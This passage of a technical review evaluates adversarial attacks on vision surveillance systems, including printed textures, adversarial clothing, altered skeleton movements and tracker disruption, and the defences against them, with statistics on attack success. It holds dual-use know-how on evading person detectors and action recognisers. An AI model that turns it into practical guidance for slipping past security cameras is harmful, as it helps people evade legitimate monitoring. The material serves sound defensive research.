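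The printed texture made one widely used model get wrong 32.1% of the predictions and 28.2% of the recognitions that it would otherwise have got right. The comparison recordings had a plain white patch in the same place, so covering part of the object does not explain the errors. When Xia and colleagues inserted the texture digitally into recorded scenes, the success rates against the same model were 32.4% for prediction and 25.8% for recognition. The attack therefore lost almost none of its effectiveness when printed and filmed, whereas the adversarial T-shirt lost 17 percentage points between digital and physical tests.

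The texture's success rate fell much more when the footage was new. In digital tests, it was 40.5% when both the scene and the object's path relative to the camera came from the training data, and 28.8% when both were new. For a texture made with ordinary expectation over transformation, the rate fell from 32.4% to 16.2%. A print-and-recapture test that reuses scenes and paths from the training data could therefore overstate how often the attack would succeed at a new site.

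The number of recordings also matters when comparing the printed results. For predicting actions, the ordinary method succeeded 28.6% of the time in print and the new one 32.1%. Those rates match eight and nine successes in 28 clips, so the new method's advantage may be a single clip.

Tests are also more useful if they show which part of a new situation makes the attack less successful. *FlyTrap* (2025), which attacks camera systems that follow a person, tests new people, new places and both together. It also uses a printed photograph of the person being followed as a control. The photograph averaged 36.0% on the paper's measure of success, so a computed pattern has to beat that score rather than zero.

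None of these textures was part of an actor's clothing. A person wearing one bends it, covers it with an arm and turns away from the camera. Xia and colleagues found that stronger blur weakened their texture, and walking quickly in dim light often causes blur.

### Distance and the tracker

Distance reduces the detail that reaches the model. A square patch that is 80 pixels wide at 5 metres is 20 pixels wide at 20 metres and covers one sixteenth as many pixels. Cameras then process this smaller image differently, for example by sharpening edges or adjusting colours. Dela Cruz and colleagues cite recent work by Zhi Cheng and others on evading pedestrian detectors over the full range of distances, and by Hui Wei and others on attacks that have to work with different cameras. They conclude that success with one camera or at one distance cannot support strong claims about real use. An average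 over distances can hide this problem, because a detector may detect the wearer at 20 metres and then miss them at 5.

Most studies of adversarial clothing report the share of frames in which the attack worked. If a detector misses someone in 57 of 100 frames, the success rate is 57% regardless of how the misses are distributed. If most of them are isolated, a tracker can bridge the gaps and keep the same identity throughout. If all 57 come in a row, the person disappears for almost two seconds at 30 frames per second, and the tracker may treat them as someone new when they reappear.

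Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that an attack on the detector has to succeed at least 98% of the time over 60 consecutive frames to influence the trackers that use it. That allows only one detection in two seconds of video at 30 frames a second. If an attack hides the wearer in 95% of frames and the frames are independent, the chance of meeting this standard in a given stretch of 60 frames is

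$$0.95^{60} + 60 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{59} \approx 19\%$$

At 57% per frame, the chance of a long disappearance is practically zero if frames are independent. Real frames are not independent, because a fold in the cloth or an awkward angle lasts for many frames. Long disappearances could therefore be more common than the calculation suggests, but we cannot tell from the average alone.

Researchers can measure the disappearances instead. *AdvSerial* (2026) simulated a traffic junction with a camera 4.5 metres above the ground and recorded the detector's confidence and the longest unbroken stretch in which it missed a pedestrian. It also tested four trackers and counted how often a pedestrian's identity changed. The attack was highly effective against the trackers that depend on the detector's output. The test goes beyond single frames, but the scene was rendered, so nobody had to wear or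 carry anything.

The frame-by-frame rate can also make an attack look weaker than it is. In the walking attack of Wang and colleagues, the detector may find both pedestrians in every frame, so the attack would appear to fail completely in a test of detection, even though the system may follow the wrong person. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) describes another attack on the links between frames, using simulated physical effects such as blur and noise. It did more damage in scenes with about 150 objects per frame than in scenes with about 21. An empty corridor may therefore be a poor place to test an attack intended for a crowded station.

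For a site that responds to alerts, the most informative unit to measure is a complete visit. A visit succeeds if the actor enters, does what they came to do and leaves without triggering the alert they wanted to avoid. Researchers can also report the frame-by-frame rate, which helps explain why a visit failed.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose that an actor makes ten visits and the attack works every time. The observed success rate is 100%, but a less reliable attack could also have had a lucky day. If the true success rate is $p$ and the visits are independent, the chance of ten successes is $p^{10}$. The lower bound at 95% confidence is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

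$$p^{10} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.74$$

Ten successes in ten trials support only the claim that the true success rate is at least about 74%. With one failure in ten, the bound falls to about 61%.

Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate of either 74% or 99%, and the difference matters greatly to someone who has to pass the camera every day. The chance of fifty successes in a row is about one in three million at 74% and about 61% at 99%.

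| Successes without a failure | Lower bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

The same reasoning limits what a defender can conclude from failed attacks. If an attack fails in all 40 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 7%. The walking attack never worked against one of the trackers in the rooftop test, but this does not prove that the tracker is immune.

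Frames from one visit do not count as separate trials. Statisticians estimate the loss of information with the formula

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the total number of frames, $m$ is the number of frames per visit and $\rho$ is the correlation between frames from the same visit. Ten visits of 100 frames each give 1,000 frames. With a correlation of 0.5, they contain about as much information as 20 independent observations. A confidence interval that treats them as 1,000 would be far too narrow.

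Researchers should also fix the number of attempts in advance and count all of them. If an attack works 70% of the time, any given ten attempts are unlikely to all succeed. But if the team films 100 attempts, the footage will more likely than not include ten successes in a row, and a demonstration video could show only that part. Wang and colleagues avoided this by calculating their real-world success rates over the whole unedited footage.

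If ten actors each made two attempts a day on three days, the 60 trials would be enough for a lower bound of about 95% on the success rate, provided every attempt succeeded and the attempts were independent. They would not be fully independent, because attempts by the same person share a body, a style of movement and often a garment. The results should therefore also be reported separately for each actor, since an average can hide differences between them. With the printed glasses of Sharif and colleagues, for example, two wearers evaded the smaller recogniser in nearly every image, but the third needed larger frames and then succeeded in 80% of images.

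## How defenders can use the two requirements

Defenders can check footage against the limits that constrain an attacker. A forearm that grows by 20% within a clip is not real, and a person who appears on the thermal camera but not on the visible one is probably still there. But defenders have less information than the researchers who set the limits. Zheng and colleagues compare each altered movement with its original, which a system on site never has. The system can check that an elbow does not bend backwards, but not that it has turned less than 12 degrees from where it would otherwise have been.

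### Checks on the body, the track and the sensors

| Check | What it catches | Typical false alarms | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bone length | Edited skeletons whose limbs stretch or flicker | Pose-estimation errors, above all when a limb points at the camera | Anything a real person performs, and edits that keep each bone at one length throughout |
| Plausible joint angles | Edited poses that no body can take | Hidden limbs, or an estimator that confuses left and right | Changes within a joint's normal range |
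| Smooth motion | Trembling and sudden jumps | Punches, falls and noisy sensors | Smooth changes, such as a deliberate crouch |
| Stable identity over time | Swapped identities and broken tracks | People crossing paths or passing behind a pillar | An altered action by a correctly tracked person, or clothing that hides its wearer from the start |
| Agreement between visible and thermal cameras | Patterns that fool only one sensor | Glass, hot surfaces and badly aligned cameras | Clothing designed for both sensors |
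| Human review of sampled clips | Acts that anyone would recognise, such as a kick | Few, but the review takes staff time | A banned person who looks ordinary |

Checks on bones and joint angles help detect someone who edits skeleton data on its way to the recogniser. They are almost useless against a truly reproducible attack, because the actor performing it has a real body, which passes the checks.

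An attacker who knows about the checks can often satisfy them. *Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack* (2022) measured how many altered movements kept to human bone lengths and joint limits in every pose. On HDM05, a clean motion-capture collection, 99.55% did so when the attack corrected its movements to fit these constraints and targeted the ST-GCN recogniser, so a check would have caught fewer than one in 200. The share fell to 57% when the attack had to produce a particular wrong label. Against another recogniser, MS-G3D, it was only 0.13%, even when any wrong label would do. Without the correction, no altered movement passed against either recogniser. The check's effectiveness can therefore depend heavily on which recogniser is attacked.

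False alarms limit how strict a check can be. Zheng and colleagues describe bone-length differences of 1% to 2% as very common in real data, and errors with an ordinary camera can be much larger. If the pose estimator misplaces a wrist by 3 cm along the arm, a 25 cm forearm appears 12% too long or too short. A threshold loose enough to tolerate that would also let through the 2% to 3% distortions of Zheng and colleagues' attack. Averaging each bone's length over many frames would reduce random errors, but would also hide a flicker.

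Even a check with a low error rate can produce many false alarms. The Sopra Steria demonstrator classifies movements about once a second, or 86,400 times a day if someone is always in view. A check that wrongly flags one in 1,000 classifications would produce about 86 false alarms a day from a single camera. It would make more sense to use these flags to choose which clips people review than to send a guard each time. This would also help with the weakness of random sampling, which rarely selects the one clip that matters.

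Dela Cruz and colleagues recommend combining partial checks, such as looking for suspicious identity switches and disagreement between visible and thermal cameras. The identity check would raise many false alarms in a busy place, because ordinary trackers mixed people up in up to 14% of crossings in the rooftop test of the walking attack. The switches that attack causes also resemble those operators are used to seeing when two people pass each other. In 2023, Nguyen and colleagues knew of no defence designed for attacks on human tracking.

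The sensor check could sometimes catch someone wearing the switchable T-shirt from Long and colleagues. By the earlier rough estimate, exactly one of the two YOLOv3 detectors would miss the wearer in about 47% of cases, and the check could flag that disagreement. Both would miss the wearer in about another 46%, leaving the check nothing to compare.

A site could also run two recognisers and flag clips on which they disagree. Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar defence for matching people across cameras, which looks for inconsistencies between several differently built models. For action recognition, the transfer results of Zheng and colleagues are encouraging, because most altered movements computed on HCN failed to fool 2s-AGCN. The two models err on 8.9% and 4.9% of unaltered recordings, so they would disagree on at most about 14% of harmless clips. That could still mean many false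 alarms, and an attacker who knows both models can try to fool them at the same time.

### Adding noise and smoothing over time

Zheng and colleagues propose a defence that changes the recogniser's input instead of looking for an attack. It makes 50 copies of the skeleton action and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate. A filter then smooths each copy over five or seven neighbouring frames. The recogniser scores all 50 copies, and the system picks the label with the highest total score.

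The noise is meant to drown out a carefully computed perturbation, and the filter relies on neighbouring frames of a real movement being very similar. The filter also removes some of the added noise, so the defence works without retraining the recogniser. Its main drawback is that it runs the recogniser 50 times per decision.

The table shows accuracy on attacked actions from the cross-view NTU data, next to the same models' accuracy on clean data without the defence.

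| Recogniser | Clean data, no defence | Untargeted attack, $\sigma = 0.01$ | Untargeted attack, $\sigma = 0.02$ | Targeted attack, $\sigma = 0.01$ | Targeted attack, $\sigma = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCN | 91.1% | 62.0% | 62.3% | 79.4% | 70.8% |
| 2s-AGCN | 95.1% | 51.0% | 42.2% | 60.8% | 50.5% |

Without the defence, the untargeted attack always succeeded, so restoring the right label in about 62% of cases is a real improvement for HCN. That is still far from normal accuracy, and the more accurate recogniser benefits less. The targeted columns matter more when an attacker wants a kick to be labelled "drinking water". They may understate the benefit, because a kick labelled "pushing" counts as an error but still raises the danger alert.

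However, Zheng and colleagues computed these attacks on the undefended recognisers and don't report recomputing them with the defence in place. The 62% therefore applies to an attacker who doesn't know about the noise and the filter. An attacker who knows about them can look for a movement that fools the recogniser on average over many noisy, smoothed copies, much as designers of adversarial clothing average over angles and lighting.

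Later tests of the method were much less favourable. *Defending Black-box Skeleton-based Human Activity Classifiers* (2022) used it as a baseline and attacked four recognisers on NTU. The paper reports that SMART, with 1,000 search steps, succeeded every time, and the bone-preserving attack of Liu, Akhtar and Mian succeeded in 89% to 95% of cases. Chang and colleagues designed their attack to avoid noise-like perturbations, so a smoothing filter probably has little to remove.

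### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Random noise can also provide a certificate, a guarantee that no perturbation below a certain L2 norm will change the label. Suppose that the recogniser gives the correct label to at least a share $p_A$ of noisy copies, and the most common wrong label to at most a share $p_B$. The guaranteed radius is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

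where $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given number of standard deviations, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses it.

The formula follows from how much the noisy copies of the original action overlap with those of the attacked one. If an attacker moves the action by a distance $r$, its noisy copies move by the same distance. In the worst case, the share with the correct label falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma)$, and the share with the wrong label rises to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + r/\sigma)$. The radius $R$ is the distance at which the two shares become equal, so the correct label remains the most common at any shorter distance.

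With $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the values of $\Phi^{-1}$ are about 1.28 and −1.28, so $R \approx 1.28\sigma$. The constrained attack on HCN at $\beta = 1$ had an average L2 norm of 0.330. Covering a perturbation of that size requires

$$\sigma \approx \frac{0.330}{1.28} \approx 0.26$$

which is 13 times the stronger noise in the table above. At $\sigma = 0.02$ the radius would be only about 0.026. The results in the table are therefore purely experimental, and the guarantee does not explain them.

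Stronger noise makes the action harder to recognise. For certification, Zheng and colleagues trained HCN with the same noise and classified 1,000 noisy copies of each action. They could guarantee the correct label for about 50% of actions at an L2 norm of 0.5, but accuracy on clean data fell by 10% to 20%.

If the attacker is a person in front of the camera, the guarantee also protects against the wrong set of movements. Suppose coordinates are in metres, a clip has 100 frames, and the guaranteed radius is 0.33.

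| Change in every frame | L2 norm over the clip | Within the guarantee | Can an actor do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forearm 2 cm longer | 0.20 | Yes | No |
| Wrist 2 cm to alternate sides | 0.20 | Yes | No |
| Straight arm slightly higher, with the elbow up 2.5 cm and the wrist up 5 cm | 0.56 | No | Easily |
| Whole body 1 cm to the left | 0.50 | No | Easily |

An L2 guarantee covers changes of a given size equally in every direction. Each frame has 75 coordinates and 24 bones, so only a small minority of the possible small changes keep every bone at its original length. The model loses accuracy to protect against many movements that no actor could make, but it has no guarantee once someone holds an arm 5 cm higher, though it may still label that movement correctly. The guarantee makes more sense against an attacker who edits the file, because that attacker can use the impossible movements.

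Cao and colleagues found that such a guarantee covered only 0% to 7% of their altered movements, depending on the recogniser and dataset. They explain that their attack limits the largest change to any coordinate, whereas the guarantee concerns the L2 norm of the whole change. Changing each of the 7,500 numbers in a 100-frame clip by just 0.01 gives an L2 norm of $0.01\sqrt{7{,}500} \approx 0.87$.

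Guarantees can also match the physical constraint more closely. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes DetectorGuard, which certifies an object detector against patches that hide an object and lowers clean performance by less than 1%. Its guarantee assumes a limit on where the attacker can change the image instead of a limit on the overall norm of the change, so it suits a badge or a small board better than an outfit that covers most of the body.

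### Recent defences for skeleton recognisers

A defence can appear strong because it blocks an attack's search, even though the model still has many weaknesses. Most attacks follow gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output. If the defence makes the gradients useless, the search fails, but an attacker who estimates them in another way may succeed. Researchers therefore need to adapt the attack to the defence before they draw conclusions from a low success rate.

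BEAT, the defence proposed in the 2022 paper on black-box classifiers, adds small networks after an existing recogniser. It trains them on altered movements whose bone lengths, speeds and accelerations stay close to those of real movements. On NTU, it reduced SMART's success rate from at or near 100% to between 32% and 73%, and an attack adapted to BEAT did only slightly better. But BEAT did little against the attack by Cao and colleagues, whose success rate fell by no more than about one percentage point.

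*QCLR* (Chen, He and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a defence that rounds every input coordinate to the nearest 0.1 and replaces some of the recogniser's internal features with the closest entries in learned lists called codebooks. If coordinates are spread evenly, a change of up to 0.005 can alter the rounded value of only about 10% of them, but each altered value shifts by a full 0.1.

Rounding has no useful gradient, so Chen and colleagues adapted the attacks to estimate gradients as if there were no rounding step. The table gives their results for a recogniser called SkeletonCLR on NTU. PGD is projected gradient descent, and APGD-DLR is a variant designed to cope with misleading gradients. TRADES is a general method for training a model on norm-bounded perturbations.

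| Defence | Clean accuracy | PGD success | SMART success | APGD-DLR success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 100% | 100% | 99.4% |
| TRADES | 63.8% | 94.0% | 100% | 83.9% |
| BEAT | 69.6% | 98.0% | 94.0% | 99.4% |
| Input rounding only | 70.6% | 84.5% | 100% | 59.9% |
| Codebooks only | 73.0% | 5.9% | 3.3% | 100% |
| Both (QCLR) | 71.0% | 6.0% | 4.1% | 54.9% |

QCLR is the best defence in the table and doesn't reduce clean accuracy here. However, the attacker can choose the method, so the figure that matters most is APGD-DLR's 54.9% success rate, which it achieved with half of PGD's budget and a third of its search steps. Chen and colleagues conclude that QCLR absorbs small perturbations and doesn't merely obscure the gradients. The results support this for the input rounding, but much less for the codebooks, which stopped two attacks almost completely and the third not at all. SMART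 got past the rounding every time. An attack that could get past both the rounding and the codebooks might succeed far more often than 54.9%.

QCLR also made successful attacks easier to notice. BASAR, which needs only the recogniser's final label, still succeeds every time by design, but its average bone-length distortion rose from 8.5% to 15.4%, and it had to move the joints four times as far. The typical attack would fail a check with a 12% bone-length threshold, which it would have passed without QCLR. Combining QCLR with such a check could therefore help against edited data. QCLR helps less against an actor, whose changes of posture are much larger than the rounding step.

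### Recent defences for person detectors

Clothing gives a clearer test, because researchers can recompute a pattern against the defence, print it and have someone wear it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested nine defences for the Faster R-CNN detector this way in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*. Two actors turned in a circle in front of the camera, and an attack succeeded in an image if the detector missed the wearer. The table shows some of the success rates.

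| Defence | Clothes made for the undefended detector | Clothes made for the norm-trained detector | Clothes made for three detectors at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 68.0% | 96.1% |
| Training on norm-bounded noise | 5.5% | 76.6% | 64.8% |
| Masking unusually busy regions | 25.0% | 50.8% | 69.5% |
| Suppressing sharp edges | 28.1% | 78.9% | 82.8% |
| Finding and removing patches | 96.1% | 68.0% | 96.1% |

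Training on norm-bounded noise looks like an excellent defence in the first column but a poor one in the second, so a site that tested it only with existing adversarial clothing would badly overestimate its protection. The single outfit in the last column evaded each of the nine defences at least 64.8% of the time. The patch-detection method made no difference, presumably because it did not detect a whole outfit as a patch.

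The rates are averages over two people and are based on only 128 images from a few recordings, so small differences between defences mean little. Zhang and colleagues also did not try to make the outfit's pattern look natural, so a guard might notice a wearer whom the detector missed. Most defences worked better when the wearer was filmed from the side, where less of the pattern is visible. This is a reason to film an entrance from two directions.

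*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) also found that adapted attacks substantially bypass existing defences. Defences that use complex or random models held up relatively well, partly because gradients through them are hard to compute. That explanation is not entirely reassuring given the QCLR results.

### Training on physical attacks or on faint noise

Adversarial training shows a model altered examples with their correct labels, so it learns to ignore the alterations. The defender must choose which alterations to use. Norm-bounded noise is easy to compute but covers the whole image, which no attacker can do physically. Patches resemble what people can wear, but the next attacker may use something other than a patch.

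Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared both and combined them in *PBCAT*. Their method places a patch at a random position on some of the objects in a training image, divides the patch into small squares and keeps the half of the squares to which the detector is most sensitive. It then adds noise of up to 4/255 to the entire image. The scores below are average precision for Faster R-CNN against attacks recomputed for each detector, so higher is better for the defender.

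| Training | Patch of Thys and colleagues | Clothing with a repeating pattern | Clothing with a camouflage pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Norm-bounded noise only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Whole patches and noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Selected squares and noise | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Training on patches alone did almost nothing against clothing, although patches resemble clothing much more than faint noise does. Training on norm-bounded noise worked better, even though such noise cannot be worn. A plausible reason is that the noise covers the whole image, so the detector cannot rely on fragile details anywhere. Adding whole patches to the noise improved results against the patch but not against clothing. The large gain came only when the method also selected the most sensitive squares.

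With the combined method, average precision on clean images fell slightly, from 96.2 to 95.4, for photographs of pedestrians and rose from 86.4 to 92.5 for rendered scenes. But the method's success depends on the detector. With DN-DETR, which has a different architecture, the score against the repeating pattern was only 16.8.

The defence that performs best in digital tests may not perform best on site. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the defence with the highest digital score against the combined outfit came fifth of nine with real clothes. Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are sufficient because attacks usually lose strength in the physical world. That is reasonable for a single attack, but it does not establish which defence will work best. Li and colleagues also ran their detector on four videos of people in adversarial clothing, and it detected the people in most frames.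 However, the videos came from the designers of the two earlier clothing attacks, so the test did not include clothes made to defeat the new detector.

For skeletons, the 2022 black-box study proposes training on both possible and impossible movements. With weights $\mu$ that add up to 1, the model minimises

$$\mu_c \mathcal{L}_c + \mu_{on} \mathcal{L}_{on} + \mu_{off} \mathcal{L}_{off}$$

where the three losses measure errors on clean movements, on altered movements that a body could make and on altered movements that break its limits. The study expects possible movements to improve both accuracy and resistance to attack, because they resemble real data, and impossible ones to add resistance because they are more aggressive. It left NTU out of its defence experiments, since noise in the recordings makes it hard to tell the two kinds apart.

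Cao and colleagues trained recognisers on their own constrained attacks, which reduced the attacks' success modestly. For the attack that moves only key joints, success against the ST-GCN++ recogniser fell from 98% to 90%. They suspect that five search steps per training example were too few to produce the difficult cases that the full attack finds. When they trained on actions in which the legs were replaced with those of a seated person, the success of that attack fell by a third, from 18% to 12%. This test is the closest of theirs to something an actor could do, but the recogniser had seen the same seated posture during training, and an actor could choose another.
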